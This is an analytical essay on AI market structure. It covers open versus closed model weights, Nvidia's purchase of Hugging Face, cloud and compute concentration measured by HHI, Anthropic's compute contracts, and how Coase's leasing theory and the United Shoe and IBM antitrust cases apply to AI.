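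A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the best closed model is today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but was well below the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but fell far short of the leading American models.

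Many buyers can accept a model that is a few months behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A company that wants a model to sort invoices gains little from the last four months of progress.

A buyer that needs a frontier model, such as a security company whose opponents may be using one, can't download one. A model that is four months behind the frontier when the buyer installs it will be about 16 months behind a year later, so the buyer has to keep testing and installing new ones and loses some of the stability it wanted. Leasing may not help, because the supplier may filter the public version, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. For our firm, an older model that answers every question about a faulty payment program could be more useful than a better one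 that often declines. The firm could also lease the frontier model and keep the open one in case the supplier cuts it off.

### Should developers publish the weights of frontier models?

By the summer of 2026, supporters feared that Washington would restrict open models, partly because Chinese models were rivalling American ones at much lower cost. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, signed a letter with more than twenty other companies urging the government to support such models. The signatories argued that open models improve security, speed up innovation and "enable sovereignty". Both men had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Hugging Face depends on people sharing them.

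Their arguments still have merit. Open weights let many companies sell the same model, which helps explain the low prices in the table. They also let outsiders audit the model itself rather than rely on the developer's description, although MAIAM points out that testing the original reveals little about altered versions. Finally, they make users more independent, because an order like the one that suspended Fable 5 for 18 days could not switch off a copy on a customer's own servers. Some governments build national models on open weights for that reason.

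The main argument for restricting the release of model weights is that nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The supplier of a hosted model with the same ability could add a filter that day, but Z.ai can't add one to the copies people already have.

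Delangue replies that defenders benefit too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and he says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. He told The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case is evidence for Delangue's view, but Hugging Face is a technology company with skilled engineers. Papadatos is worried about organisations that would be vulnerable even with the same model as their attackers.

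The lag gives defenders some time to use stronger closed models before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. AISI values it for this reason, but four to seven months is not long for a hospital to replace old systems. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for a dangerous capability that no open model has yet, because once one developer has released it, another protects little by withholding it. A restriction in one country also has limited effect when the leading open models come from another. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models. According to The Next Web, the White House's newer voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models so far excludes open ones.

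### Proposals between open and closed

One compromise is to let only verified users download the weights, which Özcan and colleagues suggest for models that pass a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. They take the idea from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which checks researchers before giving them data and holds them to security standards. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with a model without getting its weights. Verification keeps out casual misuse and makes someone answerable for each copy, but it fails completely if one verified user leaks the weights.

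Tiered release applies different rules to different models. In MAIAM's version, the lowest tier consists of deliberately limited models for learning, with open weights. Models for research and business come next, and as they become more capable, users must register, prove their identity and accept monitoring. The top tier consists of frontier models, which the public may not download. A model's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field of use is, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest one applies, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

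MAIAM would have independent bodies such as national safety institutes assign the tiers, because developers lack independent checks and legislators are slow. Getting countries to accept the same tiers would be difficult. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard and warned that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Cheng and colleagues propose OML, a format that would let a model's owner approve and charge for each use of a local copy. Ideally, the customer's machine would send the owner a coded digest of each request, and the owner would return a token valid only for that request. The model would answer normally with the token and poorly without it. The token check has to be mixed so thoroughly into the model's calculations that removing it would be as hard as retraining the model. If a separate program checked the token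 before running the model, anyone with the file could delete the check.

They prove that this protection can't be perfect against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved answers. Each approved answer helps an attacker train an imitation. Under their assumptions, the number of answers the attacker needs is proportional to (*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*², where *d* measures the model's complexity, *ε* is the average squared error the attacker will accept, and *δ* is the chance that the imitation misses that target. Halving the error requires about four times as many answers. An owner who wants strong protection therefore has to limit how many answers every customer gets, including honest ones.

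OML 1.0, the version that was built, only marks the model with fingerprints so the owner can recognise it, and relies on financial penalties after unauthorised use. A full version would keep the customer's requests private and the model's version fixed. But the owner could stop approving requests at any time, and so could cut the customer off about as easily as under hosted access.

### What the customer still depends on

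To use GLM-5.2, our firm has to find the file in a registry such as Hugging Face and convert it into a format that the firm's runtime (the program that runs the model) can read. The runtime has to support the model and the firm's chips. Lee and colleagues studied who controls these steps for llama.cpp, a free runtime that many people use to run models on their own computers.

Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 because Meta's code for its Llama models was written for expensive Nvidia hardware. He stored each weight in as few as 4 bits, with some loss of precision. At that size, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits in an ordinary computer's memory.

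Lee and colleagues collected the 7,681 changes to the program that its maintainers accepted up to March 2026. They sorted the changes by the files affected, worked out contributors' employers from email addresses and profiles, and compared the patterns with company statements and discussions. Individual volunteers' share of the changes fell from about 65% in the earliest period to about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team made a larger share. The program now runs on 17 kinds of hardware system and supports 104 families of models.

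Companies that publish models write little of the code needed to run them. Among the 69 model families with at least five changes to that code, the typical company made none of the changes for its own models, and the companies made only 6.7% of the changes overall. When Z.ai releases a new model, our firm may therefore have to wait for people outside Z.ai to add support for it.

Chip makers are more active. The largest share of hardware work, about 800 changes, went into support for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, and people outside Nvidia did most of it. Its rivals AMD and Moore Threads mainly added thin layers that let their chips use the CUDA code. Nvidia's engineers have also become active in Vulkan, an alternative meant to work on any maker's chips, and made about half of the changes there by 2026. One of them added a feature that works only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor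 asked whether a version for all makers' chips could follow.

The number of changes measures effort rather than use, and some changes matter much more than others. Downloads show a similar pattern, though, with CUDA versions at 24.3% and Apple versions second at 8.7%. The study covers only one runtime, and a company with large servers may choose a different one. It also shows that llama.cpp has given people more choice, because owners of Apple or Huawei hardware can run models they might not otherwise be able to run.

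In February 2026, Gerganov and his core team joined Hugging Face. The code kept its open licence, so anyone may still copy and change it. But Hugging Face now hosted the models, had written a main tool for converting them, and employed the people who maintained the program that runs them. Lee and colleagues call for three policies. The US Federal Trade Commission would investigate dependence on file formats and chip makers. Developers of large open models would have to show that they run on at least one system other than CUDA. Public money would pay for long-term maintenance, because the start-up funding for Gerganov's company had not provided for it.

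### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. Lee and colleagues trace the company's influence to its neutrality. Its investors included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which compete with one another but could all use a website that none of them controlled. Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant investor. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion.

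When Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face closes, the leading seller of AI chips will also own the main registry for open models and employ llama.cpp's core maintainers. Fortune's *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia* (2026) explains that people who download models need something to run them on, usually Nvidia's chips, and that the deal would help Nvidia protect that position as large technology companies develop their own chips. Nvidia will also learn which models and datasets are becoming popular, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026).

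Huang has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to every developer, cloud and chip, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware. He has a reason to keep that promise, since developers could move their models elsewhere if Nvidia broke it. But Nvidia could still favour its own chips in smaller ways without breaking the promise, for example by supporting new models on those chips first. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Nvidia would have residual control over any decisions the promise doesn't cover.

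Competition authorities were already worried about this kind of dependence. Kirkwood's *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025) reports that the US Justice Department had looked into whether Nvidia penalises buyers who also use other companies' chips, and that the French authority was concerned about the industry's reliance on CUDA. Justice Department officials have since asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* (2026). The inquiry may not lead to action, and Nvidia expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027.

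Our firm can protect itself cheaply by keeping its own copies of the weights, the conversion tool and the runtime. Its current model will then keep working whatever Nvidia does with Hugging Face. But the firm will need the registry and the maintainers again when it wants a newer model or has to replace its chips.

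## How concentrated are compute, models and talent?

A firm that keeps its own copy of the weights still has to buy chips or rent servers, and few companies sell either on a large scale. The number depends on the layer of the stack and on what one counts.

### Two measures, worked out for the cloud

The simpler measure of concentration is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The other is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every firm's squared percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so markets with the same four-firm share can have different HHIs. Four firms that together hold 65% of a market add 1,056 points to the index if they have about 16% each, but 3,847 if they have 62%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

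Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, lists the latest cloud estimates from Synergy Research Group, a market research company. They cover the third quarter of 2026, when customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure.

| Firm | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Points in the 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 16% | 256 |
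| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | 16 |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX | Not listed | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | Not listed | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve others | Not listed | About 1% each | 12 |

The four largest firms have 65% of the cloud market, and the index comes to about 1,360. The firms too small for the list hold roughly another 10% and would add only a few points. This is below 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated, and close to the score of a market with seven equal firms. Concentration has also fallen slightly. The five largest firms' contribution to the index fell from 1,435 points to 1,325 in a year, mainly because AWS lost market share.

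The result depends on how analysts define the market. The research firm Omdia put AWS, Microsoft and Google at 32%, 22% and 11% for the third quarter of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*. These shares add up to a total close to Synergy's, but their squares add up to 1,629, against 1,410 for Synergy's. Both firms count ordinary storage and databases as well as AI services. AI services make up only about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so the index for AI alone could be quite different.

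### Revenue, usage and capacity

Revenues are hard to compare across developers because developers have used different accounting methods. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as its own revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 48% of it through cloud marketplaces. Under OpenAI's old method, Anthropic's total revenue for that period would have been about $10 billion.

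Measuring usage avoids this problem but gives equal weight to cheap and expensive work. Google's models process almost 32 billion tokens a minute for outside software, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), which doesn't report how much customers pay for them. At the prices AISI used for its simulated attacks, a dollar buys about 70 times as many tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro as from Claude Opus 4.6. If those two models made up the whole market and DeepSeek processed 90% of the tokens, it would collect only about 11% of the revenue.

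Companies with more computing capacity could do more with AI, but the owner of a chip often isn't its user. Google owns about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google rents some of it to other companies and uses some for products such as search, so its frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only part of it.

### Chips, data centres and capital

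Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated layer. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Competition among those four designers therefore does little to help a buyer if TSMC's factories are full.

Nvidia leads in chip design, but, according to Epoch AI, four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. The largest of these customers can also design their own chips. About three-quarters of Google's compute runs on its tensor processing units (TPUs), and Google now sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators.

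To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated, while the cloud market has become slightly less so. One reason for the difference is that the cloud figures cover only what companies rent out, and Meta, for example, buys chips mainly for its own use.

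Capital spending will probably keep ownership concentrated. After the first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned spending for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 77% more than in 2025 and more than the $558 billion that all customers paid for cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2026. The plans also rose during the year. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* (2026) gave initial figures of $200 billion for Amazon and $175–185 billion for Google, and in July Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Amazon's spending at about $220 billion. Not all of this money goes into AI, but few other companies could raise as much.

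### The frontier developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
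| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI laboratory | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million, or roughly two-fifths of the world total. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably goes to other users, though the laboratories' share is growing. If the five were treated as a separate market, they would score about 2,220 on the index, but the minimum for any five firms is 2,000, so the score is mostly a result of counting only five.

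Revenue shares for hosted models are harder to calculate. Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its initial public offering, but OpenAI has filed only a confidential prospectus. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times its level a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with it, but its five largest customers still provide about a quarter of its revenue.

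### The largest developers are tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three biggest users in the table, lease models to their customers but own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which often sell rival models.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked into these arrangements by ordering five companies to hand over documents. In January 2025 it published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Public reports at the time put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares, so whatever influence they had came mostly through contracts.

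Some of those contracts restricted where the developer could sell. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one partnership effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own before its partner's cloud had it, and from drawing customers away from that cloud by offering them a much better model directly.

The developers promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, which FTC staff call "circular spending". Anthropic's reported commitment to Google was at least $3 billion, more than Google had invested. The arrangement limits the cloud company's risk because, as one such company noted internally, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

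The cloud companies also learned a great deal about their partners. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, several had access to core technology, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that his company could carry on without OpenAI: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The developers, in return, got computing at discounts sometimes much larger than those advertised, technical support and a say in the design of new chips.

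The evidence has limits. Many of the terms appeared in "at least one" partnership, and the published version withholds which. The documents go up to September 2024, and the staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

Amazon's investment in Anthropic has since grown to about $18 billion and Google's to about $23 billion, and the two have conditionally promised up to $35 billion more. Anthropic's commitments to them have grown even faster, to at least $110 billion for Amazon and $114.5 billion for Google. The table gives Anthropic's largest contracts with named partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

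| Partner | What Anthropic gets | Amount | End | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leases of Google's TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | AWS, including Amazon's own chips | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
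| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only for a breach or non-delivery |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In limited cases |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | In part |

Including two other deals, Tom's Hardware puts the total at $782–807 billion. This total mixes minimum payments with maximum ones, so it isn't a debt. Anthropic left its own total blank. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over ten years, about 80% of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

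The contracts expose Anthropic because most of them don't let it leave, and the SpaceX contract, which does, also lets SpaceX leave. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which gave the rent in May as $1.25 billion a month. The rent has since risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX trains its rival Grok models at one of the same sites, and once the initial periods end, it could take the chips back with 90 days' notice, only two weeks more than OpenAI gave Cursor.

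The other problem is that Anthropic's customers have no such obligations and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. The cloud providers would still have the machines if Anthropic went bankrupt, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said could happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

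Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for sales, since nearly half of its revenue now comes through their marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and could favour their own models. It has some protection because it can run Claude on four families of chips and rents compute from many providers, including several that don't develop frontier models. The cloud companies would also lose a very large customer if they drove it away.

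### Talent

Headcounts don't measure talent well, because a few dozen people who have trained a frontier model may matter more than thousands who haven't. FTC staff found that cloud companies were using their partnerships with AI developers to reach such people, and that at least one partnership let employees of one partner work inside the other. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

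A large company can also hire a start-up's team and license its technology without buying the firm. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a licence. In July 2025, Google hired the chief executive and some researchers of Windsurf, a maker of coding software, and reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence. A count of acquisitions would miss both deals, which left the start-ups in existence but without many of the people who had made them competitors.

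The largest companies also have an advantage in pay. In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed that such offers were common, and Altman had reason to exaggerate. Universities and most start-ups could not afford even a few offers on that scale.

But talent is also the input that moves most easily, because researchers can resign and take their experience with them. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it was one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic now lists the loss of key staff among its risks. Its founders still needed billions of dollars' worth of other companies' chips, so a talented team alone is probably not enough to compete at the frontier.

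### Why so few firms?

Training and research cost about the same however many customers a developer has. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about 36 cents per dollar of revenue. Serving customers cost it only about 15 cents per dollar. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend $3.64 per dollar to match its compute spending on training, research and internal use. A developer with large sales can therefore spread the cost of research over many customers, while a small one needs investors to cover the loss.

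Chips and power are also scarce. Anthropic bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and still couldn't meet all the demand for Claude. When it runs short, it usually pays more to buy compute at short notice, and a newcomer without long contracts would often have to do the same. Data centres also have to wait for electricity. In June 2026, the US energy regulator told all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

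Developers also use people's ratings of answers to improve their chatbots, and owners of large platforms can train on what people post there. The Gemini app has a billion users and OpenAI's products have about as many, which gives both companies a lot of data. This advantage may be smaller than the others, since a developer can pay contractors to rate answers.

Investors often provide capital as compute. These circular deals favour developers that a cloud company has already chosen as a partner, while newer financing favours those that lenders trust. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, with Broadcom backing most of the debt. A start-up with equally good researchers but no such backer would have to pay more or use fewer chips.

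### Rivalry is not the same as entry

The leading firms compete hard. The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June but warned that its lead could be "fleeting".

Prices for a given capability are also falling. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical work by about 25% compared with Fable 5, both without reducing its margins. It keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. Much of that money pays for training the next model, so the margin is weaker evidence of market power than it may seem. Competition from open models that trail by a few months also gives Anthropic a reason to keep prices down.

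These facts are evidence of rivalry, which neither concentration measure captures. A market split equally among three firms scores 3,333 whether they compete hard for customers or haven't changed their prices in years. But rivalry among existing firms doesn't show that a new one could join them. Axios thought Anthropic's lead was at risk largely because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI, and few newcomers could raise that much.

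Entry is easier in the cloud. Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, had 5% of the market in early 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026). One of them, CoreWeave, went from almost nothing to the top ten in two years, as TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports. By the second quarter, nine of the 40 largest providers were neoclouds, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or sell. Several also depend on a few suppliers and customers. Nscale and Lambda, for instance, are counting on Nvidia for chips and on Anthropic for tens of billions of dollars in rent.

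The newest entrants at the frontier had unusual advantages. SpaceX's AI laboratory had Elon Musk's money, and Anthropic had experienced researchers and the backing of two of the largest cloud companies. Others have entered by publishing open models a few months behind the leaders, which gives customers more choice and doesn't require newcomers to match the leaders' spending. Entering at the frontier may become even harder. Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. A newcomer would then have to outbid them for chips or wait for TSMC to make more.

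## Does leasing strengthen a dominant supplier more than selling does?

Ronald Coase argued in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) that a monopolist selling a durable product competes with its own past sales, and that it avoids this competition if it leases the product instead.

Coase imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States. She would like to sell part of it at a high price and hold back the rest. But once she has sold that part, she can earn more by offering the remaining land for less, and buyers who expect this will wait. Short leases remove the temptation, because if she cut next year's rent, the tenants who pay the high rent now would also pay less.

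### A worked example

In a simple example, a monopolist's machine costs nothing to make and lasts two periods. Ten users value a period of use at $10, $9 and so on down to $1, and a dollar next period is worth as much as a dollar now. The monopolist can earn at most $30 a period by leasing, either to five users at $6 or to six users at $5. Leasing therefore earns $60 over the two periods.

Selling earns less because early buyers anticipate the later price. Someone who buys at the start gets one extra period of use, so they will pay at most the value of that period plus the price they expect in the second period. Suppose the four users who value the product most buy at the start. The other six value the second period at $6 down to $1, and the monopolist can do no better than charge $4 and sell to three of them. The fourth early buyer values a period at $7 and expects the $4 price, so they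 will pay no more than $11.

| Sales in period 1 | Price | Sales in period 2 | Price | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $12 | 4 | $4 | $52 |
| 4 | $11 | 3 | $4 | $56 |
| 5 | $9 | 3 | $3 | $54 |
| 6 | $8 | 2 | $3 | $54 |

The monopolist can earn at most $56 by selling. It could earn $60 by selling five machines at $12 if buyers believed that it would never cut the price. But they have no reason to believe this, because after those sales it could make another $9 by selling machines to the remaining users at $3.

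The loss here is only about 7%, but it can be much larger when the seller can cut its price often. *The Leasing Monopolist* (Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1990) describes the extreme case, in which buyers are so sure of a price cut that the monopolist has to charge a low price from the start.

### The shoe-machinery and IBM cases

American courts dealt with lease-only monopolies before Coase published his theory. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1953), federal district judge Charles Wyzanski ruled that United Shoe Machinery had illegally monopolised its industry, partly through its leases. The company supplied more than 75% of the demand for shoe machinery, leased machines to about 90% of shoe factories, and refused to sell its most important machines.

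United's leases ran for ten years. A "full capacity" clause obliged the factory to use each machine for all the work it could do. United enforced this clause when a factory used a competitor's machine instead, but not when workers did the work by hand. A factory that returned a machine early paid more if it was switching to a competitor's. The rent included repairs, so a rival had to offer a repair service as well as a machine.

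Wyzanski found nothing predatory in United's conduct, and rejected the government's request to split the company into three because it made all its machines in one plant. He didn't ban leasing either, because many factories couldn't afford to buy machines and virtually all the manufacturers who testified preferred to lease. The court's *Final Decree* (1953) let United lease a type of machine only if it also offered that type for sale, on terms that didn't make leasing substantially more attractive. Leases couldn't exceed five years. After one year, customers could return a machine by paying no more than three months' extra rent, plus the cost of shipping and any missing parts. United also had to charge separately for repairs.

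The duty to sell was mainly meant to create competition for United. Wyzanski expected sold machines to reach a second-hand market, where they would compete with United's own. Competitors could also buy a machine, study it and copy any features that no patent protected. The government found this remedy inadequate and took the case back to the Supreme Court in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1968). A year later, United agreed to sell enough assets to cut its market share to a third.

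The government had sued IBM over similar practices in 1952. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the complaint alleged that IBM refused to sell its tabulating machines, charged a single price for rental and repair, and limited what customers could do with the machines. In 1956, IBM settled by accepting a consent decree, which a court can enforce. It agreed to sell its machines on terms that were not substantially more favorable to IBM than its lease terms.

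Wiley and colleagues note that most customers kept renting, but the trade journalist Hesh Wiener credits the decree with creating independent businesses that leased and traded IBM machines. A duty to sell can produce competitors even if few users want to buy, because traders can buy machines and lease them out. The decree lasted for decades, and the Federal Register (1996) records the agreement that set end dates for its remaining provisions.

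### Did the shoe leases keep rivals out?

Economists later questioned whether United's leases had done what the court thought. Critics associated with the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist can't get customers to accept a harmful restriction for free. For example, suppose customers will pay a monopolist $20 for the first period, and a rival will offer the same service for $10 in the second. With short leases, the monopolist collects $20 and then $10, for a total of $30. If it sells the machine, it also collects $30, because no buyer will pay more than $10 for the second period. To get customers to sign a two-period lease, it still can't charge more than $30 in total, so it gains nothing by keeping the rival out this way.

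Masten and Snyder (1993), in *United States versus United Shoe Machinery Corporation*, report that newer models had overcome this objection by showing that exclusion can be profitable even if the monopolist has to compensate its customers. One such model, by Wiley and colleagues, depends on the rival needing a minimum number of customers to cover its fixed costs. A customer who expects everyone else to sign with the monopolist assumes the rival will never enter the market, and so loses almost nothing by signing too. The monopolist can then get every customer to sign in return for little compensation.

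Coase's theory also fits United badly. It works best with short leases, since a very long lease is almost a sale, but United's leases originally ran for 17 years. The company cut them to seven years after an early legal challenge and then raised them to ten at its customers' request. If United had been leasing for Coase's reason, the court's five-year limit would have strengthened its monopoly.

Masten and Snyder explain the leases instead as an efficient way to serve customers. A factory that bought a bad machine would have needed a warranty to get its money back, but leasing gave United a reason to keep the machine running and to provide advice and service. Blair and Boylston Herndon (2004), in *United Shoe Machinery Revisited*, likewise conclude that most of the company's practices helped competition.

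The extra charge for switching to a competitor is harder to explain as a service to customers. Wiley and colleagues reply that the charge was well below what the factory owed for the rest of its lease, and that United would waive the full-capacity clause for a reasonable time so that a customer could try a rival's machine. But the government had documented 90 cases of United using that clause or a similar one. The evidence against Coase's motive is fairly strong, but the evidence on exclusion is mixed, and most of it concerns particular clauses rather than leasing itself.

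### Does Coase's argument fit AI?

Many customers of hosted AI pay for each request and can stop at any time, which is about as short as a lease can be. Coase's theory would predict this arrangement, but the theory applies only to a monopolist with a durable product, and no developer has a monopoly on frontier models.

Models are durable because their weights never wear out, but they go out of date within months. Wiley and colleagues give the example of the slide rule, which an engineer in 1972 could expect to last a lifetime. A year later, electronic calculators had left it with almost no market. A developer that sold its best model outright would soon have a better one to offer the same buyers.

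Market growth weakens the theory further. Coase's monopolist cuts its price because its best customers have already bought. A developer growing as fast as Anthropic keeps finding new customers who would pay full price, so an early cut would cost it a lot of money. Developers can also sell smaller, cheaper models to customers who won't pay for the largest one, without lowering its price.

A related effect matters more for AI. Suppose a customer values a year's use of an old model at $10 million and a year's use of its successor at $12 million. If the customer owns a copy of the old model, it will pay at most $2 million for a year's use of the new one. If it leases, the supplier can retire the old model, and the customer might then pay up to $12 million. Competition normally keeps the price far below that, and a downloadable model from another developer protects the customer almost as well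 as owning the old model.

Copying gives developers a simpler reason to lease. A second-hand shoe machine could replace only one new machine, but a buyer free to resell a model's weights could supply the whole market at almost no cost. Even a developer with no market power would want to prevent that. It might also want to stop people from removing the model's safeguards, which is Shevlane's argument for structured access. Wyzanski wasn't troubled that United's competitors could copy its designs for free, since the law didn't protect the unpatented ones. The same remedy applied to a frontier model would let competitors copy the entire product.

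### How lock-in lets a supplier charge more

A short lease should make it easy to leave, so the supplier's power depends on what leaving would cost. Suppose a company is renewing a three-year contract for an AI service, and moving to an equally good rival would cost it $3 million. The supplier can charge up to $1 million a year more than the rival before the company would save money by leaving. In general, if moving costs *S* and the contract runs for *T* years, the highest premium is *S*/*T* a year. If the company could rely on the rival's price for six years, it would leave at a premium above $500,000 a year.

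A company that owned a copy of the model might face the same $3 million cost of moving, but it could keep using the copy at no extra charge, because the seller can't raise the price of something it has already sold. Leasing therefore strengthens a supplier most when the customer is locked in. Without lock-in, a customer on a short lease can switch suppliers more easily than one that has spent its budget on a purchase.

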